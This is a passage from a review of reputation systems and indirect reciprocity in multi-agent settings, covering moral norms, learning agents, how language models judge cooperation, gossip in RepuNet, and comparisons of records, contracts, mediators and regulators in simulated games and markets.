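Omar made one mistake and saw the other two events correctly, yet he and Nora now disagree about three people. If Nora then helps Rosa, Omar will think badly of Nora too.

Under image scoring, Nora and Omar would disagree only about Pia, because Rosa helped and Sam refused, and the recipients' reputations don't matter. Under simple standing, they would also disagree only about Pia in this sequence, because helping is always good. But if Rosa had refused Pia, Nora would have condemned Rosa and Omar would have approved. Using more information lets a norm make finer distinctions, but it also gives errors more ways to spread.

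A public verdict prevents this. If one observer judges each event and everyone adopts the result, Nora and Omar agree about Pia before Rosa meets her. If the observer makes the same mistake as Omar, everyone wrongly considers Pia bad for a while. But nobody's reputation suffers for refusing her, and she can recover by helping someone good.

Gossip can have a similar effect if it reaches enough people. In the population model in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, one randomly chosen agent at a time adopts another's opinions. After as many exchanges as there are agents, 37% of the original disagreement remains, and after three times as many, 5% remains. Opinions that agree can still be wrong, because Nora is as likely to adopt Omar's mistake as he is to adopt her correct view.

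### Agents that had to learn the rules

The search for stable norms shows which norms can survive once everybody follows them, but not whether agents will arrive at them. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents can reach such norms by learning from their own rewards.

The agents learned by Q-learning, an old and simple method. Each agent kept a table of how well each action had worked in each situation. It usually took the action with the best entry and occasionally tried one at random. Ten agents met in random pairs, and both members of a pair chose whether to give up *c* so that the other would receive *b*. A central observer then labelled each agent 1 or 0 by stern judging.

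The agents didn't know what the labels meant, so they could have learned to help those labelled 1 and refuse those labelled 0, or the reverse. Either convention can sustain cooperation, but a mixture of the two cannot.

The learning agents mostly learned to defect and ignore the labels. With *b* at five times *c*, they cooperated barely more often than when the observer labelled everyone 0. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy their more successful neighbours, had predicted about 70% cooperation under the same norm. Even with *b* at ten times *c*, the learning agents reached only about 40%. If nobody else pays attention to labels, an agent gains nothing from a good one, so universal defection remains an equilibrium however well the observer judges.

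Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added agents that always helped those labelled 1 and refused the rest. When these fixed agents made up 20% of the population, the others learned to do the same. Second, they rewarded each agent partly for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. This made agents more cooperative, but some settled on one meaning for the labels and some on the other, and cooperation never exceeded 75%. When they combined these rewards with just 5% fixed agents, cooperation reached at least 90%.

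In a harder version, the agents also had to learn how to assign the labels. An agent earned nothing for judging well, and had little reason to learn to judge while others ignored the labels. Without fixed agents or the special rewards, cooperation failed entirely. When fixed agents made up half the population, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%, and adding the special rewards raised it to 80%. With both, the agents usually settled on image scoring, even though theorists consider it unstable. Image scoring may be easier to learn because the verdict depends on a single fact.

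Later learners have done better, at least when they are given the norm. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on a range of games, including some in which cooperating is always the best choice. A fixed version of stern judging was enough to increase cooperation. Both the learning method and the games differed from those in earlier work, so it is unclear which explains the improvement.

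In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Lin, Poupart and colleagues placed a single learner in a population that already followed simple standing or stern judging. Their method builds a model of how the others judge and act, and uses it to calculate how each choice will affect the learner's reputation and then its income. The learner worked out both whom to help and how to rate others, and achieved 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Several standard methods learned to do the same thing in every situation. However, this learner only had to discover an existing convention, whereas the 2021 agents had to create one.

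### Language models as judges

Language models have learned from human writing, so they already have some idea of what "good" and "bad" mean. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* reports how 21 models, all from early 2025 or before, judge donors. The researchers wrote 43,200 short scenarios about two named people. In each one, they told the model that it had earlier thought well or badly of the recipient, described whether the donor helped, and asked for a one-word opinion of the donor.

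The table shows how often some of the models rated the donor good:

| Model | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
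| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |

Nearly all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which approved of almost everything. The models differed much more in how they judged behaviour towards bad recipients. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring, and GPT-4o was closer to simple standing. Gemma 2 27B fell between image scoring and shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came near stern judging. In most model families, larger and later versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing.

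The verdicts also depended on details that are not part of any of these norms. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted the average approval rate by up to almost 10 percentage points. Context had a larger effect, and the models were much less willing to excuse someone for refusing to help a bad recipient when the scenario described what help would cost and achieve, for example that the recipient needed money to eat.

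Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4, often declined to judge donors, especially those who had refused to help. The researchers excluded these answers, so the approval rates for those two models cover only the cases they judged.

To predict the effect on cooperation, the researchers simulated 100 people who adopted a language model's verdicts. Each person always helped, never helped, or helped only those with a good reputation, and people tended to copy whoever earned more. When *b* was five times *c* and everyone agreed on each person's reputation, people helped about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.

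Cooperation collapsed under Llama 2 7B's verdicts because helping a good recipient raised the donor's chance of a good verdict by only 15 percentage points. By a rough calculation, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, that increase is worth at most 0.75 in later help, which is less than the cost of helping.

When people kept private reputations instead, the ranking changed. Llama 3.3 70B, the best judge with shared reputations, produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judging was close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. This fits the example of Nora and Omar, since disagreements spread easily under stern judging and not at all under image scoring. Before choosing a norm for a language model that judges conduct, a designer therefore has to know whether its verdicts will go into a shared record.

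These predictions assume that everyone consults the same model and always accepts its assessment. People who use different models, or overrule them, would disagree more.

Instructions can change a model's norm, though not always for the better. When the researchers told four models that the goal was to maximize cooperation, the models' verdicts moved towards image scoring, which is not the best norm for a shared record. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, its approval of people who helped good recipients fell from 85% to 2%.

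Newer models have similar difficulties in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. It found 128 norms that sustain cooperation even when contributing brings little benefit. Under all of them, players should contribute if both partners are good, and a good player should not contribute if exactly one partner is bad.

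They then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players, and both models' judgments came close to image scoring. After the researchers explained that defection is sometimes acceptable and that the norm had to resist free riders, the models more often approved of holding back when both partners were bad. They still seldom approved when only one was bad. That reluctance would in theory let free riders spread, but it is understandable because holding back also hurts the good partner.

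Under 12 of the 128 norms, a population can also get stuck with nearly everyone in bad standing. Once too few players are good, those with bad reputations rarely find the good partners they need to restore their standing. Wei and colleagues suggest giving players with bad reputations a fair chance to recover even when good partners are scarce.

Language models can also play the donation game and judge each other. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents based on eight models play the game and told them to pursue their own long-term interest. No pair met twice. When agents could not comment on each other, those based on six of the models never helped, and those based on the most cooperative model helped 36% of the time. When recipients could publish a comment on each donor, agents helped between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

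Zhu and colleagues also replaced the comments with a 0 or 1. When the two signals had no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply, much as it had among the Q-learning agents. Telling the agents that 1 was positive and 0 negative helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with written comments. A comment can describe what the donor did as well as give the recipient's opinion of it, so readers can judge the act for themselves.

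## Gossip and choice of partners among language-model agents: RepuNet

In the donation games that Zhu and colleagues ran, every comment was public and no two agents met twice. Gossip usually works differently. People tell a story to one acquaintance, and they go on dealing with partners they like. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system called RepuNet for language-model agents that gossip in private and choose their own partners. ("MASs" are multi-agent systems.)

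In RepuNet, each agent keeps its own opinions of the others instead of relying on a central score. Each agent also keeps a list of the agents it is willing to deal with again. An entry on this list is a one-way link, so one agent can drop another that still wants to deal with it.

### One encounter, step by step

The agents in the experiments included Liam, whose instructions describe him as self-interested, and Aisha, whose instructions describe her as altruistic. Suppose Liam cheats Aisha.

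1. Aisha writes a short opinion of Liam, covering his trustworthiness, his willingness to help and his competence, and gives him a score from −1 to 1. If she already had an opinion of him, she revises it.
2. She also updates her "self-reputation", a description of how she thinks she comes across to others.
3. She decides whether to form a link to Liam, or to keep the one she has.
4. She decides whether to gossip about him. If so, she picks a listener from her network, say Emma.
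5. Emma summarises what she heard and rates how credible it is on a five-point scale. She considers Aisha's reputation and how much of the gossip she heard earlier seemed unreliable.
6. Emma forms or revises her own opinion of Liam. If she has a link to him, she decides whether to cut it.

The language model makes each of these decisions in response to a prompt, without a formula for combining the evidence. RepuNet records opinions separately for each role played by the agent being judged, because a careful investor might still be a dishonest borrower.

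### Three dilemmas

Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small chat model from 2024. They told half to be self-interested and half to be altruistic. The agents started without links and faced three scenarios, each repeated five times:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.
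- **Energy saving.** Agents decide whether to join a voluntary programme that cuts electricity use, which helps the community but makes their homes less comfortable. They can change their minds after every five rounds of conversation.
- **Investment.** A trustee proposes how to share the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee either honours the agreement or breaks it.

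Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system, a method called ablation. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, with the spread they report:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 (±0.04) | 0.85 (±0.03) | 0.98 (±0.02) |
| Without gossip | 0.90 (±0.04) | 0.81 (±0.04) | 0.96 (±0.01) |
| Without reputations | 0.46 (±0.21) | 0.29 (±0.07) | 0.26 (±0.34) |
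| With neither | 0.09 (±0.07) | 0.19 (±0.06) | 0.17 (±0.08) |

The full system seems to have changed the behaviour of both kinds of agent. If all 20 played the prisoner's dilemma equally often, a rate of 0.93 means the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86% of the time, and a rate of 0.09 means even the altruistic ones cooperated at most 18% of the time. RepuNet also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with two other models, from 0.10 to 0.95 with Qwen3 plus and from 0.25 to 0.95 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

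The results for agents with gossip but no reputations are harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% when they removed either the reputations or the whole system, but their figures show this only when the whole system was removed. Without reputations alone, cooperation was between 26% and 46%, and it varied so much between runs of the investment scenario that the average means little.

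### What the ablation cannot separate

The experiment has no condition that removes only the agents' ability to cut links, so the separate effect of controlling access is unknown. The agents could have cooperated because they feared a bad reputation, or because cooperators found each other and cut their links to the rest. Telling these explanations apart would require a version in which agents form the same opinions but cannot choose their partners.

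Removing reputations takes away agents' opinions of others, their self-reputations and the information they use to decide about links, all at once. It also removes a repeated reminder of good conduct, because the prompts for writing a reputation name trustworthiness and helpfulness as the qualities to look for. An agent that has to describe itself by these standards after every encounter might behave better even if no other agent read the description.

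Other experiments provide limited evidence on the missing comparison. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether groups of eight language-model agents show effects that social scientists would expect. Letting agents change partners, rather than keeping partners fixed, had the expected positive effect in 85% of comparisons and the opposite effect in 7.5%. This suggests that choosing partners helps by itself, although the setting differed from RepuNet's. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) also let eight agents keep or drop links, but it used the same rewiring rule in every condition, so, like RepuNet, it cannot isolate the effect of choosing partners.

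Older simulations, in which agents follow fixed rules, show that the value of gossip depends on what agents can do with it. *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017) describes a model where agents in groups contribute to a common fund. Gossip led to more cooperation when agents could use it to leave for a better group than when they could only refuse to contribute to a bad one. Leaving also avoids the harm that refusing to contribute does to a group's honest members.

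### Why gossip added so little

In RepuNet, gossip raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs. Zhu and colleagues found a far larger effect, but the two results are compatible because gossip played a different role in each experiment.

In the game that Zhu and colleagues used, agents alternate between giving and receiving. A donor gives up *c* now and can receive *b* in the next round, which it values at *γb*, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. Helping is therefore worthwhile if *γb* ≥ *c*, provided that the next donor would refuse to help someone who had refused. Without gossip, the next donor cannot know who has refused, so an agent always does better by refusing. Public comments reached everyone and were the only way for bad conduct to have consequences.

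In RepuNet, 20 agents met over many rounds and could learn about each other directly. Each piece of gossip went to a single listener, who might already have had an opinion of the agent being discussed. Gossip would matter more if agents rarely met the same partner twice, but RepuNet's experiments did not test this.

In another task in *Bias Cascade*, which involved gossip and temporary exclusion, sharing reports as gossip did better than keeping them private in about 68% of comparisons and worse in 30%.

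Zhu and colleagues also tested whether lies would make public gossip useless. They added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars. The ordinary agents compared the public comments with their own experience and gave less to partners who repeatedly defected. A single defector that stayed silent also received less help over time. However, most reports were still honest because there were only two liars.

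When the agents knew which round would be the last, those based on reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as theory predicts for players with no future gains to protect. Agents based on some chat models kept cooperating. Results from chat models may therefore overstate how well a reputation system works, since some of the cooperation doesn't depend on it.

### Mostly praise

Ren and colleagues used software to classify the tone of gossip in the energy scenario and found that about 90% of it was positive. One agent, for example, called another's attitude to the programme "just remarkable". Agents that were talked about more often had higher reputations, a pattern they contrast with gossip among people.

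This looks like the rating inflation on eBay, but some of the praise was probably deserved, since about 85% of agents were taking part in the programme by the end of the runs. If agents gossiped as often about each non-participant as about each participant, and always praised participants, then praise of participants would account for 85 of the 90 percentage points of positive gossip. The other 5 points would be praise of non-participants, who would be the subject of 15% of gossip, so a third of the gossip about them would be positive. Ren and colleagues do not report this share, which would be more useful than the 90% because deterrence depends on how often others hear about bad conduct, however much praise there is for good conduct.

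Fear of retaliation, which kept many eBay buyers quiet, is an unlikely explanation here because the agent being discussed was absent. The prompts may have had some influence, since they describe sharing a view with a friend as "effective and constructive". The type of model probably matters too. Zhu and colleagues asked each recipient to choose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Reasoning models mostly criticised donors who had refused to help, while chat models, including GPT-4o mini, mostly stayed neutral. A neutral comment can still report the refusal, but a reader who relies on its tone will miss the warning.

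Giardini and colleagues use the term "courtesy equilibrium" for a system in which users keep giving each other good reports, and argue that it weakens deterrence. They also describe a simulation in which agents search a grid for food. Agents that obey a norm against attacking others that are eating their own food do worse than cheats that ignore it. Once the norm-followers tell each other who the cheats are, they do about as well as the cheats, but this gain disappears when the cheats bluff and overly favourable mistakes spread.

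Agents may also gossip less when unprompted. RepuNet prompts every agent to consider gossiping after each encounter. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) studied unprompted behaviour on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, and found less gossip there than on PTT, a comparable forum for people. A working system may therefore have to prompt agents for reports, much as Cairn's designers proposed to do with automatic ratings.

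### When exclusion ends observation

As RepuNet ran, agents with high reputations formed dense clusters and agents with low reputations lost their links. This protects cooperators from persistent cheats, but it can also leave a reformed or wrongly judged agent with no dealings in which to repair its reputation. Cairn's score filter had the same effect.

Gossip cannot easily help such an agent. After hearing gossip about an agent it has met, a listener is prompted only to decide whether to disconnect, and it cannot form a link with an agent it has never met. An agent that loses a partner through negative gossip therefore needs another direct encounter to regain one, even if later gossip is positive.

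Ren and colleagues hoped that gossip would keep opinions up to date when agents no longer met. But gossip has to start with someone who has seen the agent recently. If everyone has stopped dealing with Liam, nobody has anything new to say about him, and his score stays the same. The cooperation rates in the table would not reveal that an honest agent had been wrongly isolated, because an agent that nobody deals with does not lower them. Ren and colleagues did not test whether an isolated agent could recover.

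One way out of the trap is to reserve some dealings for agents with poor records, as EigenTrust did for newcomers. Suppose an honest agent has two false bad reports and no good ones, so its Beta score is 1/4. It needs two good reports to get back to 1/2. It can never earn them without trial dealings, but with a 10% chance of a trial in each round, it takes 20 rounds on average.

An excluded agent can also repair its reputation if others observe it outside the dealings from which it is excluded. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), agents that learn from rewards share opinions with others within a set distance. An agent's reputation stays the same when nobody observes it. In one of the games, agents gather apples from a common field that recovers only if they leave enough behind. Nearby agents can see what the others do, so an agent with a bad reputation can show restraint in front of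 them even if none would choose it as a partner. Gossip made the agents in this game less aggressive and their harvests more sustainable.

### Gossip in a larger population

RepuNet had 20 agents, and Zhu and colleagues used groups of five or nine. Whether gossip would work among thousands is a separate question. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose a way to estimate this before running a large experiment:

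effect = coverage × response

Coverage is the share of decisions in which the agent has relevant information about its partner. Response is how much that information changes the decision. If information arrives by several routes, the effects of the routes add up, apart from any interactions between them.

Wu and Xiao first tested this on agents that follow simple rules and do not use language models. Whenever an agent refused to help, the victim told four randomly chosen agents. Agents who had heard about a partner's refusal were a fifth as likely to help that partner. In a second version, every refusal went on a public record.

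| | Coverage | Change in the rate of helping | Change ÷ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private gossip, 10 agents | 0.75 | −0.387 | −0.52 |
| Private gossip, 1,000 agents | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.54 |
| Public record | about 0.93 | about −0.48 | −0.52 |

The last column shows the response, calculated from the other two columns. It hardly changes with population size, so the agents were about as willing to punish in a large population as in a small one. With private gossip, however, they almost never knew whom to punish. The public record remained effective at every population size tested.

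Helping fell in all these cases because informed agents withheld help. The agents' underlying willingness to help was fixed, so the simulation measures how much punishment reaches those who refuse to help, but not whether punishment would make them behave better.

### Reach times lifetime

A short calculation explains why private gossip fades. Suppose each refusal produces *f* messages, each message lasts *τ* rounds on average, and an agent refuses in a share *k* of rounds. At any time there are then about *k* · *f* · *τ* live messages about that agent. Its next partner is one of the *N* − 1 others in the population, so the chance that this partner has heard about it is roughly

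coverage ≈ *k* · *f* · *τ*/(*N* − 1)

In the simulation, *f* was 4, *τ* was about 10, and agents on average refused about 35% of the time before any punishment. That gives 14 live messages about a typical agent. Among 1,000 agents the formula predicts a coverage of 0.014, close to the 0.013 that Wu and Xiao measured. (It breaks down among ten agents, where there are more messages than agents to hold them.)

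If gossip needs a coverage of at least 0.3 to be useful, it fails beyond roughly 48 agents in this example. Either telling eight agents instead of four or making each message last twice as long would raise the limit to about 94. The size at which gossip fails therefore grows in proportion to reach times lifetime. Wu and Xiao confirmed this in further simulations, where two settings with different reach and lifetimes but the same product both failed at about 63 agents.

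Limited memory weakens the relationship. In an earlier version, each agent could hold only 20 messages, and the population limit grew much more slowly than reach times lifetime. Wu and Xiao's likely explanation is that new messages pushed out old ones. If *λ* messages arrive per round and there is room for *M*, the effective lifetime is about

1/(1/*τ* + *λ*/*M*)

With the same numbers as above and room for 20 messages, telling four agents gives an effective lifetime of 5.9 rounds and a product of about 24. Telling ten shortens the lifetime to 3.6 rounds, so the product rises only to 36. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Wu and Xiao also changed how they measured failure when they removed the memory limit.

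They also ran small societies of language-model agents with one scripted defector. Among eight agents, gossip led to ten refusals, some of which set off others. Among 64 agents, gossip reached none of the 945 decisions.

RepuNet's links might remain useful in larger groups even if its gossip doesn't, because an agent that keeps the same few partners continues to learn about them directly. In Wu and Xiao's rule-based simulations, cooperation based on direct experience collapsed between 20 and 40 agents when partners were random, but returned when partners were fixed. RepuNet's experiments used 20 agents, the low end of that range, so they provide little evidence about larger groups. Even if established links survive, newcomers and agents looking for new partners would still need information about strangers.

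A public record is available to every agent, but agents still have to respond to it in a useful way. In *Bias Cascade*, making reputations public in a game of rotating help had the expected positive effect in only 40% of comparisons and the opposite effect in 55%. The groups had only eight agents, so these results probably have more to do with how agents responded to the reputations than with how many agents the information reached.

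### Counts and percentages

Language models differ in how they respond to reputations. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models distinguished more sharply between partners with high and low scores than models trained mainly to follow instructions did. A model can also react differently to the same facts depending on how the record presents them.

In thousands of separate trials, Wu and Xiao asked models whether to give up one credit so that a partner would receive three. A single report that this partner had kept a credit in an earlier round stopped the main model they tested from giving at all. An identical report about someone else had no detectable effect.

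They then varied the number of reports and the stated size of the population. Some prompts gave only the number of people who had complained. Others also gave it as a percentage of the population. The table shows how often two of the models gave when 25 people had complained:

| | 40 participants | 200 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, count only | 75% | 71% | 79% |
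| Claude Sonnet 5, with percentage | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash, count only | 21% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash, with percentage | 4% | 33% | 54% |

Each figure comes from 24 decisions. The prompts with counts used milder wording, so figures can be compared fairly within a row but not between rows. With counts alone, neither model showed a consistent effect of population size, but with percentages, both became more generous as the population grew. Claude Sonnet 5 switched abruptly from never giving to almost always giving, while DeepSeek changed gradually.

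The 25 complaints are 62.5% of 40 participants but only 2.5% of 1,000, so a record that shows this percentage makes the same conduct look better in a larger population. Even if everyone sees the record, the effect can disappear because participants stop responding to it.

The size of the population is also the wrong basis for comparison, because most of the 1,000 participants have never dealt with the partner. Twenty-five complaints are damning if the partner has had 30 dealings but may be unremarkable if it has had 10,000. A count alone cannot distinguish these cases either. A record that gives complaints as a share of the partner's dealings can, and that share does not shrink merely because more agents join.

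## Visible records compared with exclusion and enforcement: CoopEval and a simulated market

When everyone can read a record, each agent still has to decide how to respond to it. Contracts and mediators leave less for the agents to decide. A contract can make cheating unprofitable in the current deal, and a mediator can carry out the exchange for both sides. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared records with these alternatives using the same models and games.

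They tested six models, all released before 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.
- **Public goods.** Three players each keep 1 point or contribute it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally.
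- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to entrust more money to the other, who quadruples it. The other decides, without seeing this choice, whether to share the proceeds.

In the basic record condition, players met random partners and saw what each partner had done in the last three rounds. A deeper version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done, what their partners had done before that, and so on. In a third condition, players kept the same partners. In all three, players knew there was an 80% chance of another round.

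In the other two conditions, each player proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players voted on the proposals. A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a published plan that depends on how many players delegate. A contract attaches a payment between players to each action and takes effect only if everyone signs.

The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate:

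| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Partners' histories | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Deeper histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Repeated partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

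In the first two games, each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the group's total, so the score is the share of choices that were cooperative (with early rounds counting for more where the game repeats). In the trust game, however, the two players earn 20 between them whenever the first entrusts the money, even if the second keeps all of it. The 0.67 for partners' histories, the best result for records in any game, therefore measures only how often the first player entrusted the money.

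### Why every mechanism could have worked

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can each sustain, as an equilibrium, any outcome that is better for every player than some equilibrium of the original game. They prove the same for repeated partners and deep records, if another round is likely enough. The low scores for records therefore do not reflect a theoretical limit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does, by awarding 2 points to anyone who cooperates and taking them from the other player. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 and defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting earns 1.

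A mediator could promise to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If your partner delegates, you earn 2 by delegating and at most 1 by not delegating.

Records and repeated partners can deter defection only through its consequences in later rounds. Suppose each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players defect against anyone who has defected in the last three rounds. A player who defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the next three rounds that take place. The expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, nearly twice the gain.

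The proof for records needs deep records because shallow ones, like image scoring, do not distinguish exploiting a partner from punishing a cheat. For shallow records, or records that stop after a few rounds, the paper proves the weaker result that nobody gains by being the first to defect. Players may still not find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment. The experiments used three-round histories, so only the weaker result applies to them.

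Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms, so the theorem does not show that players will come to cooperate.

### Why records fell short

Weak incentives do not explain the results. In the traveller's dilemma, a player who undercuts a partner gains 1 but can then lose 3 in each of the next three rounds, an expected loss of 5.9. This threat is much stronger than in the prisoner's dilemma, yet the result with records was only 0.04.

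Defection in the first round explains more of the poor results. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Models then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so bad records led to more bad records. But three of the models also often defected in the first round when they kept the same partner, and scores there were still 0.33 and 0.36. Those players apparently recovered from a bad start more often.

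Surprisingly, models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. This weakens the incentive to build a good record, although partners with a bad record received even less cooperation. Timing confounds the comparison, because partners without a history appear only in the first round. By later rounds, a player may have lost points to someone else and become more cautious with everyone.

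The players in *CoopEval* readily punished defection but did not reward cooperation, the opposite of the problem with the lenient judges that Wei and colleagues tested.

Tewolde and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons players gave for their choices. When players could see records, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions, and none mentioned reciprocity. Reciprocity did appear occasionally when players had repeated partners. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in their donation games, where agents that refused to help tended to point out that the recipient could never repay them and overlooked that others might hear about the refusal.

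Too much information is another possible cause. *The Memory Curse* (2026) links longer recall to weaker cooperative intent in language-model agents. Deeper histories also did worse on average in *CoopEval*, but most of that difference comes from the trust game. Across five prisoner's dilemma settings, which varied the length of the history and the chance of another round, deeper histories did worse in three and better in two. Longer histories did not steadily reduce cooperation either. With plain records, the score was 0.49 when players saw two rounds, 0.41 with three and 0.42 with four.

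As the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, the prisoner's dilemma score with plain records fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32, which seems to contradict the theory. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that cooperation generally increased when agents valued the future more.

Part of this fall may come from how *CoopEval* calculates its scores. *CoopEval* ran a fixed number of rounds instead of ending games at random, and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it. The first round therefore counts for about 30% of the score when the chance of another round is 70%, but at most 13% when it is 90%. If players cooperate most in the first round, as their treatment of partners without a history suggests, the score would fall even if they behaved identically in all three settings.

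Two features of the design also made records less useful. Players saw raw histories and had to judge them alone, with no shared rule for which defections were justified. They also could not refuse a partner, so they could punish a defector only by defecting, which went on their own record. *CoopEval* therefore tests observation without shared judgment and with very little control over access, and its results are weaker evidence about systems that have all three.

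When the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned most, the average scores for repeated partners, mediation and contracts rose sharply to at least 0.99, while the score without a mechanism fell to 0.02. They could not run this test on records, because every game with records mixed many models. Records might also do better in a population without weak players, or cooperation might collapse.

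### Eight versions of one market

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a similar set of mechanisms in a setting closer to real trade. Their market had 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and told to care only about their own total utility. Each agent produced one of three goods, losing 1 utility for each unit it made and gaining 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. An agent that made two units and swapped each for one it needed would therefore gain 4 overall.

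Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. In every condition, agents could send messages and had a record of their own dealings with each partner, including a lifetime summary and details of the last five rounds.

The market ran for 200 rounds. Programmed defectors that never delivered joined in stages: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, when they made up 47% of the population. The table shows the utility of the average honest agent, added up over the rounds:

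| Condition | Rule | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both parties delegate a trade, neither can defect | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Link-cutting | Agents see public scores, and can drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Regulator | Warnings, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, then suspension for three rounds | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | No added rule | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
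| Contracts | Either party can propose a binding contract; breaking it costs 6 | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public score | Everyone sees a running score of each agent's trades | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Paid complaints | Filing costs 1; a guilty agent pays 5 and the victim gets 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The totals are also not a measure of resistance to defectors, because the order after 50 rounds, before any defector arrived, was already almost the same as the final order.

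The market with the public score started with lower utility than the one with communication only (283 compared with 318), and the defectors cannot have caused that difference. The change in utility between the first and last 50 rounds is a better guide to how each market coped with them. Utility fell by 10% with the public score and by 11% with communication only, so the score seems to have given almost no protection. Utility barely changed with link-cutting or the regulator.

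The score might add little because agents already remembered how each neighbour had treated them and had few neighbours to learn about. The experiment therefore measures what a public score adds to direct experience, and provides little evidence about its value among strangers.

The formula also favoured newcomers. Each agent started with a perfect score of 1, and each trade changed it to

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × outcome

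where the outcome is 1 for a completed trade and 0 for a defection. A defector that had just arrived looked at least as good as any established trader. After cheating in its first five trades, it still had 0.59. The Beta score, which starts newcomers at 0.5, would have been down to 0.14.

The regulator acted directly instead of relying on other agents to respond to a score. It acted against any agent that, over five rounds, defected in more than 40% of its trades or cheated the same partner at least three times. It also acted against agents that produced or traded too little. These rules work well against defectors that always cheat. An agent that cheated in a third of its trades and spread the cheating over many partners would have escaped both defection rules. The regulator produced the most equal results, but honest agents earned less than they did with mediation.

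### What link-cutting adds

The link-cutting market also had public scores, and its total was 247 higher than the total in the market with scores alone. Agents in the link-cutting market could also ask for new links, so the difference may come as much from finding better partners as from excluding bad ones. Each market was run only once, so the difference may also be partly luck.

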